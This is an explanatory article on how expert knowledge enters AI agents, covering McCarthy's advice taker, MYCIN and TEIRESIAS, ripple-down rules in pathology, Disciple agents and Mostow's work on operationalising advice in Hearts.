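# Giving AI Agents Expert Knowledge: Rules, Concepts and Coaching, and Where They Fail

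## How an expert's knowledge can enter an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions to achieve a goal. Many agents learn only from data, by training on examples or practising towards a given goal through trial and error, and nobody supplies rules or concepts for the task. Others get part of their skill from a person who already knows the work. For example, a chest physician can give a diagnostic program rules for reading lung tests, and a laboratory manager can write two pages of instructions for an agent built on a language model. The expert can then watch the agent work, say what went wrong and supply the missing knowledge.

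Researchers have worked on giving machines expert knowledge since the 1950s, and language models have made it a practical concern again. *Nurture-First Agent Development* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in building agents has moved from raw capability to encoding knowledge, because a general model lacks the specialised expertise that a practitioner would want behind a consequential decision. Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs with Codified Human Expert*, describe a case at the engineering company Siemens. A few people there knew how to turn simulation data into useful charts, and helping everyone else took up their time. The team wrote the experts' rules and design principles into a language-model agent, and reports that non-experts could then get expert-level results.

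### Agents, policies and learning

Suppose a hospital has a robot that carries blood samples from the wards to the laboratory. Its state consists of its position, its battery charge and the people in front of it. Its actions are to move along a corridor, wait, call a lift or recharge. An agent's policy maps situations to actions. A crude policy for this robot would be to go to the charger when its charge is below 20 per cent and otherwise take the shortest way to the laboratory.

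An agent can also search, which means trying out sequences of actions on an internal model of the world and comparing where they lead before acting. The robot searches when it compares several routes on a floor plan before setting off. Chess has far too many possible sequences to follow to the end of the game, so a program stops partway and scores the position it has reached with a formula called an evaluation function.

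Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a number, the reward *r*. The robot might get ten points for a delivered sample and lose one for every minute on the way. Learning aims at the policy that collects the most reward over the long run. In one common method, Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s*. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, give the rule for revising that estimate after each step:

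Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *s*′ is the state the agent reaches, the maximum is taken over the actions *a*′ available there, γ sets how much future reward counts, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and what the latest step suggests. If the corridor past radiology fills with lunch trolleys at noon, the estimate for entering it then will fall, and the robot will learn to take another route. But it will deliver many samples late before it learns this, although any porter in the building could have told it about the trolleys on the first day.

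A language-model agent is a newer kind of agent. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines it as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, requests an action such as a database query. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. For example, an agent asked why a sample arrived late might look up the delivery record, then the lift log for the same half hour, and then write its answer. Willison had earlier collected 211 rival definitions of "agent" from readers, and people in the field were already complaining about the word in the 1990s.

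Some writers use a stricter definition. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reserves the term "agentic" for systems that receive a goal rather than a specified task, choose their own tools, keep track of their state from step to step, and deliver finished work without human intervention. Under that last condition, a human teacher can step in only before or after a run. Such systems are now ordinary products, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 of the most widely used. The index uses words like "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computation, without attributing human-like intentions to the software, and they are also only shorthand when applied to the hospital robot.

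### The expert, the engineer and the coach

A domain expert is a person skilled in the task, who need not know how to program. In the hospital this could be a head porter with twenty years in the corridors. For most of the history of the field, somebody had to stand between such a person and the machine. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this go-between the knowledge engineer: someone who works intensively with an expert, draws out what the expert knows and organises it so that a program can use it. (The computer scientist Donald Michie had suggested "epistemological engineering". Feigenbaum found that unpronounceable and shortened it.)

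An expert's knowledge is hard to draw out because much of it is tacit, meaning the expert uses it but cannot fully state it. Feigenbaum writes that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". His remedy was to work through many very specific cases, since people can often say what they would do for a particular patient even when they cannot describe what they do in general. Half a century later, *KnowPilot* (2026) starts from the same problem. Its agent gathers experts' practical knowledge through dialogue and stores the exchanges as memory for later tasks.

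Coaching is a repeated loop in which an expert watches an agent, says what is wrong and supplies knowledge to fix it. The coach may be the domain expert in person or an engineer acting for one. The loop runs as follows:

1. The agent acts. The robot delivers a noon sample eleven minutes late.
2. The coach inspects what happened. The log has the robot standing still outside radiology.
3. The coach diagnoses the cause. Perhaps the robot had no information about lunch trolleys, or its sensors registered a trolley as a wall, or an old rule made it give way to everything that moves.
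4. The coach corrects that cause, with a new fact, a repaired concept or a narrower rule.
5. The coach rechecks, both on the case that failed and on cases that used to go well. A ban on the radiology corridor at noon may send the robot past intensive care instead.

Diagnosis takes the most skill, because the three suspected causes look the same from the corridor and call for different repairs.

Feigenbaum's example of the loop is PUFF, a program for interpreting lung-function tests. It was an early expert system, a program that reasons from rules taken from specialists. The engineers wrote each piece of an expert physiologist's knowledge as a rule, added it and ran more cases. The expert was "sometimes surprised, sometimes frustrated" by gaps in the rules and by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the rules. The work used 100 cases and under 50 hours of the expert's time, and produced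 55 rules. On 150 new cases, PUFF and the expert agreed about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match in severity counted as agreement. Because PUFF was compared with the expert's own readings, these figures measure how well the knowledge transferred, not how often the expert was right.

Najar and Chetouani sort a coach's advice by how much the agent has to fill in. General advice, such as "keep left in narrow corridors", is complete in itself, and the expert can write it down before the agent moves. Contextual advice makes sense only at a particular moment. For example, "Not that one!" is useless unless the agent can work out from its current state which lift the porter meant. Contextual advice can be guidance about the next action or feedback on the last one. Feedback may be only a grade, or it may include the correct action.

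### Where the knowledge goes in

An expert's knowledge can enter an agent at several points. The table gives the main ones, with the head porter's version of each.

| Form | What the porter supplies | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | "If the charge is below 20 per cent and there is no sample on board, go to the charger." | The conclusion or action that follows when the stated conditions hold |
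| Advice on actions | "Stay out of the radiology corridor at noon." | The choice among the actions open to the agent |
| Search guidance | "Try the service lift before the public ones." | The order in which a planner examines options, or the scores it gives them |
| Rewards and limits | Five points off for blocking a doorway; no entry to isolation wards, ever | What a learning agent practises towards, and what it may do on the way |
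| Named concepts | "Congested corridor", "urgent sample" | The terms in which the agent represents its situation |
| Written instructions | A two-page guide to handling samples | The text from which a language model works |

The porter's knowledge about radiology could go into most of these rows. The choice matters because the agent must always obey a limit, but a large enough reward elsewhere will outweigh a shaping reward, which is an extra reward that a designer or expert adds to guide learning. Even within reinforcement learning, Najar and Chetouani find four places where advice can act. The porter's warning could become a penalty in the reward function, a lower estimate Q for entering the corridor, or a lower probability of that action in the policy. It could also act at the moment of decision, steering the robot away this time without changing what it has learned. A penalty in the reward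 function has the widest effect, because the learning rule passes that effect back to the earlier moves that led towards the corridor.

Unlike the other entries in the table, a named concept such as "congested corridor" doesn't make the robot do anything by itself. But a rule about congested corridors is only as good as the test for congestion it uses.

Najar and Chetouani summarise a five-step account, going back to research of around 1980, of how a system uses advice: it receives the advice, converts it into an internal representation, converts that into a usable form, integrates the result with what it already has, and judges whether the advice was good. The third step is called operationalisation. For example, "Don't get in the nurses' way" names no action that a robot can perform, so a person or program has to turn it into something like "when a person approaches and the corridor is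 under two metres wide, stop against the wall". In many of the systems they survey, a programmer fixes by hand what each signal from the teacher will mean. This requires programming skill for every new task and prevents teachers from using their own signals.

### Telling, showing and rating

People also teach machines without stating anything. In a demonstration, the expert performs the task. The porter steers the robot by remote control for a morning, and a learning program fits a policy to the recording. With preference ratings, the porter watches two recorded runs and picks the better one. After many choices, a program infers a reward function that gives the preferred runs higher total reward, and the agent then trains to maximize that reward.

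Najar and Chetouani define advice as anything a teacher can communicate without performing the task. This includes preference ratings, as a kind of feedback, but excludes demonstrations. For judging what an expert's stated knowledge is worth, it is more useful to ask whether the expert or the program does the generalising. When the porter says "avoid radiology at noon", the porter has already generalised, and a colleague can read the condition and the action and object to them. If the porter only turns left at noon, or prefers the run that turned left, the program has to infer the reason, and it may pick the trolleys, the time of day or the colour of the floor.

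However, showing and rating have the advantage that they can convey tacit knowledge. A porter who could never write down how to pass a bed in a narrow corridor can still demonstrate it forty times, or recognise when it is done badly.

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, a chapter from the expert-systems literature, describes building a knowledge base as transferring information from an expert to a program. It contrasts this with programs that find generalisations independently from a set of data, and places Patrick Winston's 1970 work on learning concepts somewhere between the two. Winston's teacher chose the sequence of examples and non-examples from which the program learned, without stating a definition. A well-chosen sequence can convey a good deal of what the teacher knows.

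### McCarthy's advice taker

*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) is an early proposal for a program, called the advice taker, whose behaviour people could improve "merely by making statements to it". They would need little or no knowledge of how the program worked. McCarthy presented the proposal at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958, and later writers usually date it to 1959.

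McCarthy drew a contrast with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which learned from experience by adjusting the weights on the factors in its evaluation function and by remembering positions from which it had lost. These methods worked for the kinds of change the programmer had anticipated. McCarthy thought no scheme then in view could have discovered anything as abstract as the principle of the opposition in checkers, which a human teacher can simply explain. He concluded that a program able to learn something "must first be capable of being told it".

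The system was to be instructed mostly in declarative sentences, which describe a situation, whereas ordinary programs consist of commands. Commands run faster and require no previous knowledge, but declarative sentences can be combined with what is already stored in the program, depend much less on the order in which they arrive, and don't require the instructor to know the program's current state. McCarthy and Minsky, who planned the system together, described it in an MIT progress report as a way to instruct a computer in both declarative sentences and commands.

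In McCarthy's worked example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport, and the program works from sixteen premises. Several use a relation written "at": the man is at the desk, the desk and the car are at home, and home and the airport are at (that is, in) the county. Another makes the relation transitive, so if *x* is at *y* and *y* is at *z*, then *x* is at *z*. Home is walkable and the county is drivable. The program deduces from one rule that a man at the desk can walk to the car, since the desk and the car are both at home, which is walkable. It deduces from another that a man at the car can drive from home to the airport. Other premises chain these two steps into a plan that gets him to the airport, and the last turns the plan's first step into a command to walk to the car.

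In the discussion afterwards, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the sixteen that mattered, and whether a taxi might be cheaper. He also objected to the paper's use of "at". A man at his desk is next to it, so the word seemed to mean something like "part of or near", and nearness is not transitive, or everything would be near everything else. McCarthy answered that he had not been trying to capture the English word. He used "at" as a convenient label for the relation between a place and a sub-place, and he meant the example to show the kinds of reasoning involved, not to give practical travel advice.

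Researchers still ask two questions from that exchange. The first is when telling a program something works better than having it learn from data. Samuel's program could improve without a teacher's explanations, but only in ways a programmer had set out in advance. McCarthy's proposed program would have learned a new abstraction from one sentence, provided that someone could state it and the program could retrieve it when needed.

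The other question is whether a concept means the same thing in the machine as it did to the expert. This depends on what researchers now call grounding, the link between a concept's name inside the machine and the things in the world it is meant to refer to. McCarthy explained to Bar-Hillel what he had intended by "at", but his explanation didn't change the program, in which "at" meant whatever the premises allowed. If a second instructor had taken the word to mean "near" and added that the desk is at the window and the window is at the street, the program would have validly deduced that the desk is in the street.

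## Rules taken from experts and corrected case by case

McCarthy's advice taker remained a proposal, but by the mid-1970s a group at Stanford University had a working program whose skill came almost entirely from statements by specialists. The program, MYCIN, advised hospital doctors on treating bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) explains that a laboratory needs 24 to 48 hours or more to identify a bacterium from a patient's sample. A heart surgeon whose patient falls ill often has to choose drugs before then, and MYCIN was meant to stand in for the infectious-disease consultant.

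### One rule, and how the program uses it

*The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) prints Rule 36 in full. Under this rule, if the organism is Gram-negative (it loses a violet dye that other bacteria keep), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN began with about 200 such rules and grew to about 500.

The program applies its rules by backward chaining, working back from the conclusion it needs to the facts that would support it. To identify an organism, it collects all the rules that conclude something about identity and tests their conditions. If a condition depends on a fact the program doesn't have, finding that fact becomes a new goal, and the program tries the rules that could establish it. If none of them does, the program asks the doctor, and if the doctor doesn't know either, it ignores the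 rule that needed the fact.

A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY to see the reason for a question. In one consultation, a question was whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. Typing WHY three times displayed the chain of goals above the question. The answer would help determine whether the organism was a contaminant, which would help determine whether the patient had a significant disease and then what to treat. These explanations took the programmers little work because each one displays the rule in use.

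The 0.6 in Rule 36 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN project, the project's physicians kept using phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". Certainty factors turned those phrases into numbers a program could combine.

Suppose the laboratory is sure of all three conditions in Rule 36, so that the rule contributes its full 0.6. A rule that Davis and colleagues print also points to *Bacteroides*, with a factor of 0.7, if the infection is a primary bacteraemia (an infection of the blood itself), the sample came from a normally sterile site, and the organism got in through the gut. The doctor is sure of the first two conditions but only 0.6 sure about the gut. MYCIN treats a set of conditions as no more certain than its weakest member, so this rule contributes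 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Two positive factors *X* and *Y* combine as *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*):

0.6 + 0.42 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.768

Each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap between the combined certainty factor and 1, and the order of the evidence doesn't affect the result. But weak evidence adds up quickly. Ten rules at 0.2 each give 0.89, even if all ten reflect the same underlying fact. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges this problem, and *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) shows that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the functions MYCIN used to combine them.

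In practice this seems to have done little harm. In 1979 two members of the project, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases with every factor in the rules rounded to a coarser scale. When they allowed only six values between 0 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in three cases and the recommended drugs in none. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases, but the drugs changed in only three. The test was easy to pass, since one antibiotic often covers several organisms. Still, the rules seem to have been useful mostly because of which facts the experts had tied to which conclusions, and much less because of the numbers.

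### Finding the missing rule with TEIRESIAS

At first, a physician stated a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer turned it into code for MYCIN. Randall Davis built a companion program, TEIRESIAS, so that the physician could add knowledge without the programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* prints one full session, which Davis staged by deleting a rule from MYCIN to create a fault to correct.

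MYCIN had attributed a patient's blood infection to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The physician rejected *Pseudomonas* and said the list should have included *Klebsiella* and a type of *Proteus*. TEIRESIAS traced the *Pseudomonas* conclusion to Rule 184 and displayed the rule, which gives weak support to *Pseudomonas* when the organism is a Gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen and its broader family is unknown.

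The physician accepted the rule but said that the organism's category should have been known to be Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. TEIRESIAS then listed the two rules that could have led to that conclusion and starred the condition on which each had failed. One applied only to infections caught in hospital, and this patient had fallen ill elsewhere. The physician judged both rules correct and agreed that neither should have applied here, which meant that a rule was missing.

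TEIRESIAS then prompted the expert for a rule that would classify this organism in this patient as one of the Enterobacteriaceae. Like Feigenbaum, Davis preferred such narrow questions to open ones, because the expert may be putting into words something nobody has singled out before.

The physician typed two conditions: the infection is a primary bacteraemia, and the site is one of the sterile sites. TEIRESIAS, which worked largely by matching keywords, turned these into four, partly because it took "infection" in two senses. One of the spurious conditions required the patient to have caught the infection in hospital, so the rule would have failed on the case that prompted it. TEIRESIAS translated its code back into English, which let the physician see the mistake and fix it with a few keystrokes.

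TEIRESIAS then checked the new rule against what Davis calls a rule model, a statistical summary that the program compiles from the existing rules on a topic. The model for an organism's category drew on six rules. Those that mentioned the site of the culture and the type of infection usually also mentioned the portal of entry, the place where the organism got into the body. The new rule mentioned the first two but not the third, so TEIRESIAS proposed adding "the portal of entry is the gut", taking the value from this patient's record, and the physician agreed. It also proposed adding a conclusion about the organism's identity, which the physician turned down.

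TEIRESIAS reran the consultation, and all three errors were gone. With the category known, Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule that needed the category now added *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. The program also stored the physician's reason for the change. MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by old rules that seemed to make no sense.

One new rule could fix every error here because they all came from removing one rule. Davis says that the method suits a nearly complete rule base, and that early on, when whole areas of a subject are missing, an expert does better to work on groups of rules. The condition about the gut may also be too narrow. It guaranteed that the rule would work for this patient, but the rerun tested no other patients. The rule models have a similar weakness. Because TEIRESIAS interprets new rules in the light of existing ones, it may "continue stubbornly down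 the wrong path" if the existing ones are wrong or unrepresentative.

### How specialists rated MYCIN's advice

An early evaluation of MYCIN was hard to interpret because it was unblinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore ran a blinded test on meningitis cases, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatments the patients had actually received were included as a tenth set of prescriptions.

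Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the 100 prescriptions. They didn't know that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator judged it equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable cause |
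|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, on ten patients. The result supports little more than the claim that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists at this task. The hospital's own doctors matched MYCIN on the majority count by prescribing more. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those a single drug or none would have been enough. The test also started from a tidy written summary. Yu and colleagues left open whether a doctor on a ward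 would enter the right facts or take the advice.

The column of percentages also shows how little the evaluators agreed. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the eight evaluators. The other four wanted a second drug alongside it and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Because the evaluators were evenly split, MYCIN did not win a majority, and no set of rules could have satisfied all eight.

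### Whose rules, and in whose words

Teams that build rule bases often handle such splits by following a single expert or a single hospital, which makes the rules consistent but local. In 1976 Jan Aikins, a member of the MYCIN group, passed on a warning from Ken Vosti, a Stanford professor of infectious diseases, that even if Stanford's specialists could agree on the certainty factors, East Coast specialists probably wouldn't. Aikins feared that the more exactly the group defined its numbers, the more doctors would find something to reject.

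The words in the rules caused the same kind of trouble. MYCIN asked whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and the rules that used the answer depended on the doctor and the rule's writer meaning the same thing by that word. Rule writers could attach a clarification for users who asked for one, but *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that this wasn't guaranteed to remove the ambiguity.

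The group also argued about whether medical knowledge can be split into separate rules. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had given many of them factors as low as 0.05, expecting the program to act only when several applied together. Clancey objected that nobody can weigh a fact independently of everything else about the patient. The program might combine half a dozen faint signs and infer a fungal infection, but a doctor who saw them together might instead ask why this patient had been on corticosteroids. Yu answered that the signs were independent, and that writing a separate rule for every combination would have required many more rules. The scores suggest that Yu's approach worked well enough for meningitis, but Clancey's worry applies to any method that asks an expert for general statements one at a time.

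*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, a later analysis of MYCIN, adds that the rules leave out the models of disease that justify them. For example, a rule against giving tetracycline to young children works without stating the reason, which is that the drug can stain developing teeth. A program that has only the rule can't tell when a more serious danger should override it.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

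The University of Texas at Austin's *Interaction with Expert*, a page of course notes, describes a 17-year-old girl with a persistent fever, headache, lethargy and heart symptoms. A diagnostic program gave lung cancer a score of 0.81, but the correct diagnosis was endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. The physician who reviewed the case said lung cancer fit the symptoms but that nobody would expect it in a patient so young. The developers then added rules that excluded certain cancers based on the patient's age.

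That physician already had this knowledge about lung cancer when the rules were first written, and mentioned it only after seeing an absurd diagnosis. This is one teaching example, but it matches Feigenbaum's experience with PUFF.

Getting knowledge out of experts and into a form that a program can use takes longer than building the program that reasons with it. Researchers call this wider problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. MYCIN's reasoning program was separate from its medical rules, so a team could build a new expert system by replacing those rules with rules for another subject. The team still had to write the new rules, and *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* says this could take several person-years by hand. The work also never ended, because drugs and practices change and every new rule can interact with the old ones.

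Some philosophers have argued that the bottleneck has a deeper cause than a lack of time and tools. Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus turned the idea into an objection to expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986). On their account, beginners follow rules, while experts recognise a situation as similar to others they have met and see what to do. If an engineer presses an expert for rules, they argue, the expert will fall back on the ones beginners learn, and a program built from those rules will perform like a competent beginner.

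Experimental psychology gives the objection some support. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe shoppers who chose between four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own judgements with plausible theories, much as an outside observer would. However, shoppers with no real difference to detect are very different from specialists at work. Ericsson and Simon, in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), argued that people report fairly accurately what they are attending to while they work on a problem, and much less accurately why they did something afterwards. This favours asking experts about the case they are working on.

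Some studies have found that formulas fitted to experts' judgements were more accurate than the experts themselves. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to predict that clinician's judgements. He did not use the true diagnoses to fit these formulas. On average, the clinicians' judgements correlated 0.28 with the true diagnoses, and the formulas' predictions correlated 0.31. Robyn Dawes found the same with a committee that chose graduate students. The committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with how well the students later did, and a formula fitted to those ratings correlated 0.25.

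A formula can beat the person it copies because it applies that person's usual weights every time, without tiredness or distraction. The skill these programs captured was a very simple rule, and whatever the clinicians did beyond it made their predictions slightly worse. This weakens the support that the Dreyfuses' case seems to get from the programs having captured the skill without asking anyone for a rule. Dawes later reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979) that weighting every factor equally did even better, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.48 on the same two problems. In these tasks, the useful part of the experts' knowledge was which factors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and experts can usually state both. The rounding of MYCIN's certainty factors also supports this.

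In these problems, the list of scores was fixed and nobody predicts the outcomes well. The girl with the fever is a different kind of problem, because a single fact, her age, should override a whole pattern of symptoms. A weighted sum handles such exceptions badly. An expert notices them at once, but only when looking at the actual case.

### Ripple-down rules

Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney built a method on that last observation after struggling to maintain GARVAN-ES1, an expert system that interpreted thyroid tests. In *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), Compton and Jansen argued that experts justify their conclusions rather than report how they reached them, and that they fit each justification to the context and the alternatives under discussion. If so, an engineer should ask the expert only what distinguishes the current case from one the program has already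 handled, not for a general rule.

Ripple-down rules do this by storing every correction as an exception to the rule that went wrong. In the basic version, each case gets one conclusion:

1. The program tests the first rule. If its conditions hold, its conclusion becomes the provisional answer, and the program moves on to that rule's exceptions. If they don't hold, it moves to the next rule at the same level.
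2. When there are no more rules to test, the provisional answer stands.
3. If the expert disagrees, the program shows the new case next to the *cornerstone case*, the stored case that led someone to write the rule behind the wrong answer.
4. The expert gives the right conclusion and picks one or more features that the new case has and the cornerstone case lacks.
5. The program adds these as a new exception, after any existing exceptions to that rule, and stores the new case as its cornerstone.

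In an invented example, a laboratory uses a program to comment on thyroid tests. TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, rises when the gland produces too little hormone. Free T4 is the thyroid's own hormone, and thyroxine is the same hormone taken as a tablet. The program starts with no rules, so it makes no comments.

| Case | TSH | Free T4 | On thyroxine? | Program's comment | Pathologist's comment | Condition the pathologist picks |
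|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | High | Low | No | None | Underactive thyroid | TSH is high |
| Ben | High | Normal | No | Underactive thyroid | Mildly underactive; repeat the test | Free T4 is normal |
| Carla | High | Normal | Yes | Mildly underactive; repeat the test | Thyroxine dose may be too low | Patient takes thyroxine |

Ben's rule is an exception to Anna's, and Carla's is an exception to Ben's. To write Carla's rule, the pathologist just had to compare her results with Ben's, and the only difference was the tablets. The new rule can't change Ben's comment, because its condition is false for him, or Anna's, because the program never reaches the new rule in her case. TEIRESIAS lacked this protection, and so does an engineer who adds a sentence to a language-model agent's instruction file. The protection covers only stored cases, so a patient whom the program had handled correctly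 may get a different comment after the change if nobody stored the case.

Suppose a fourth patient, Dov, takes thyroxine and has a high TSH and a low free T4. The program will report an underactive thyroid without mentioning the dose, because the rule about thyroxine sits under Ben's rule and Dov's case never reaches it. The pathologist has to add a rule about thyroxine again in another part of the tree. Ripple-down rules lead to this repetition, but in return nobody ever has to understand the whole rule base.

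A later version, Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules, allows several independent conclusions for one case, so a single blood test can receive one comment on the thyroid and another on the kidneys. Kang, Preston and Compton tested this version with a simulated expert in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*.

Pathology laboratories have used the method for over thirty years. The first system in routine use, PEIRS, ran at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that a trainee pathologist built about 2,000 rules for it, all but about 200 of them while the system was in daily use. It supplied comments, which a pathologist checked, for about 100 of the laboratory's 500 daily reports. PEIRS ended when the hospital bought a new information system that couldn't exchange cases with it.

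Its successors, from the company Pacific Knowledge Systems, include more than 800 rule bases, which pathologists build themselves after a few days of training. The largest has about 16,000 rules. In one that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, adding rules took about 28 hours in the first year and about ten hours or less in each later year. *Ripple Down Rules*, a set of lecture slides from the University of New South Wales, gives totals from the logs of a large private practice. Its pathologists added 16,558 rules in 353 hours, or 77 seconds a rule, while the system interpreted 6.3 million cases. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), which draws on the company's logs, found that experts went on adding rules for years and didn't slow down as the rule base grew. One would expect them to slow down if each new rule could upset the others.

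The 77 seconds cover only the time a pathologist spends selecting features on a screen. Before opening the editor, he or she has already read the report, disagreed with it and noticed why, all during work the laboratory was paying for anyway. That may be the method's real saving, but it depends on a job in which an expert already reads the cases.

Beamtree (2023), which sells the software, cites a study of over 7.5 million reports from 12 laboratories in 2011, in which 85.4 per cent went out with no human check. This reflects how far pathologists trusted their own rules, not how accurate the comments were, since the pathologists decided which reports needed checking. Most of the other figures also come from people with an interest in the method, and *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* discloses that Compton holds a small stake in the company.

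The method has spread less widely than one might expect from these numbers. According to the same source, somebody with earlier experience of ripple-down rules had pushed for the method in all but one of the known industrial applications. One firm, Erudine, used it to reproduce the behaviour of old business software, where the required outputs were sometimes so complex that constructing the right answer was a large job in itself. The approach probably works best where the correct answer is as short as a pathologist's comment, which is a sentence or two, and an expert can recognise it at a glance.

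### Teaching a Disciple agent

With ripple-down rules, the expert decides how general each correction should be by choosing its condition. The Disciple agents, from George Mason University, do part of that generalising themselves. *User-Agent Interactions in Mixed-Initiative Learning* (Marcu, Boicu and Tecuci, 2001) describes one that an expert in military engineering could teach to plan around damaged roads and bridges. The agent breaks a task into simpler tasks until it reaches ones that somebody can carry out directly.

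In their example, a unit has to cross a river where the bridge has been destroyed. If the agent has no acceptable proposal, the expert supplies one: use a fixed military bridge, because it can carry enough weight and the gap is only 12 metres. The agent can't interpret that sentence, so it searches its ontology, a structured catalogue of the objects in the field and their properties, for relations that might express the same reason and lists them for the expert. The expert picks the right ones: the bridge carries 70 tons, the unit's heaviest wheeled vehicles weigh 20 tons and its heaviest tracked vehicles 40, and the bridge can span 17 metres. An engineer can easily recognise these expressions without knowing how to write them in the agent's formal language.

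The agent uses this one example to build a rule with two sets of conditions. The narrow set covers only this unit, this site and these measurements. The broad set covers any military unit and any gap, within wide limits, as long as the bridge is strong and long enough. The right condition should lie between the two. When the agent later proposes the same step elsewhere, the rule becomes more general if the expert approves and more specific if the expert rejects the step.

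Disciple thus takes over the task experts find hardest, which is stating a rule formally and at the right level of generality. But the expert and a knowledge engineer must first lay out how the expert solves problems and build an initial ontology. The agent can propose only reasons that use concepts in the ontology. If the objection to a bridge is that the riverbank is too soft, and the ontology has no entry for soil, none of the proposed reasons will be right until someone adds that entry.

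## Turning advice into something the machine can do

A program can have every concept in a piece of advice and still be unable to follow it. Mostow (1983), in *A Problem-Solver for Making Advice Operational*, gives an example from the card game Hearts: "don't lead a suit in which some opponent has no cards left". A programmer can define each of these words exactly, but the program still can't follow the advice because players don't see their opponents' cards.

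In Hearts, each player in turn plays one card, and these cards form a trick. Players must follow the suit of the first card if they can, and the highest card of that suit takes the trick. Each heart adds one point to the score of the player who takes it, the queen of spades adds thirteen, and the lowest score wins. A player who has run out of the suit, or is "void" in it, may play any card, including the queen of spades. The player who led the suit then often takes the queen.

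*Operationalizing Heuristics* (Mostow and Hayes-Roth, 1979) defines operationalisation as turning well-defined but "non-effective" expressions into ones that a program can execute. The advice about void suits is well defined, since at any moment an opponent either has spades or does not, but it is non-effective because the player lacks a way to find out which is true.

### Substitutes for a hidden fact

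A program that can't see the cards has to test something else. *Learning to Use Operational Advice*, by Fürnkranz, Pfahringer and colleagues, lists the tests that came from Mostow's work on Hearts, and two kinds are relevant to void suits.

One test checks whether an opponent has failed to follow suit earlier in the game. Players must follow suit if they can, and nobody receives new cards during play, so a single failure proves that the opponent has no cards left in that suit. But the test can't detect an opponent who has run out of spades and hasn't yet had to show it, so the program will make the next spade lead with no warning that it is dangerous.

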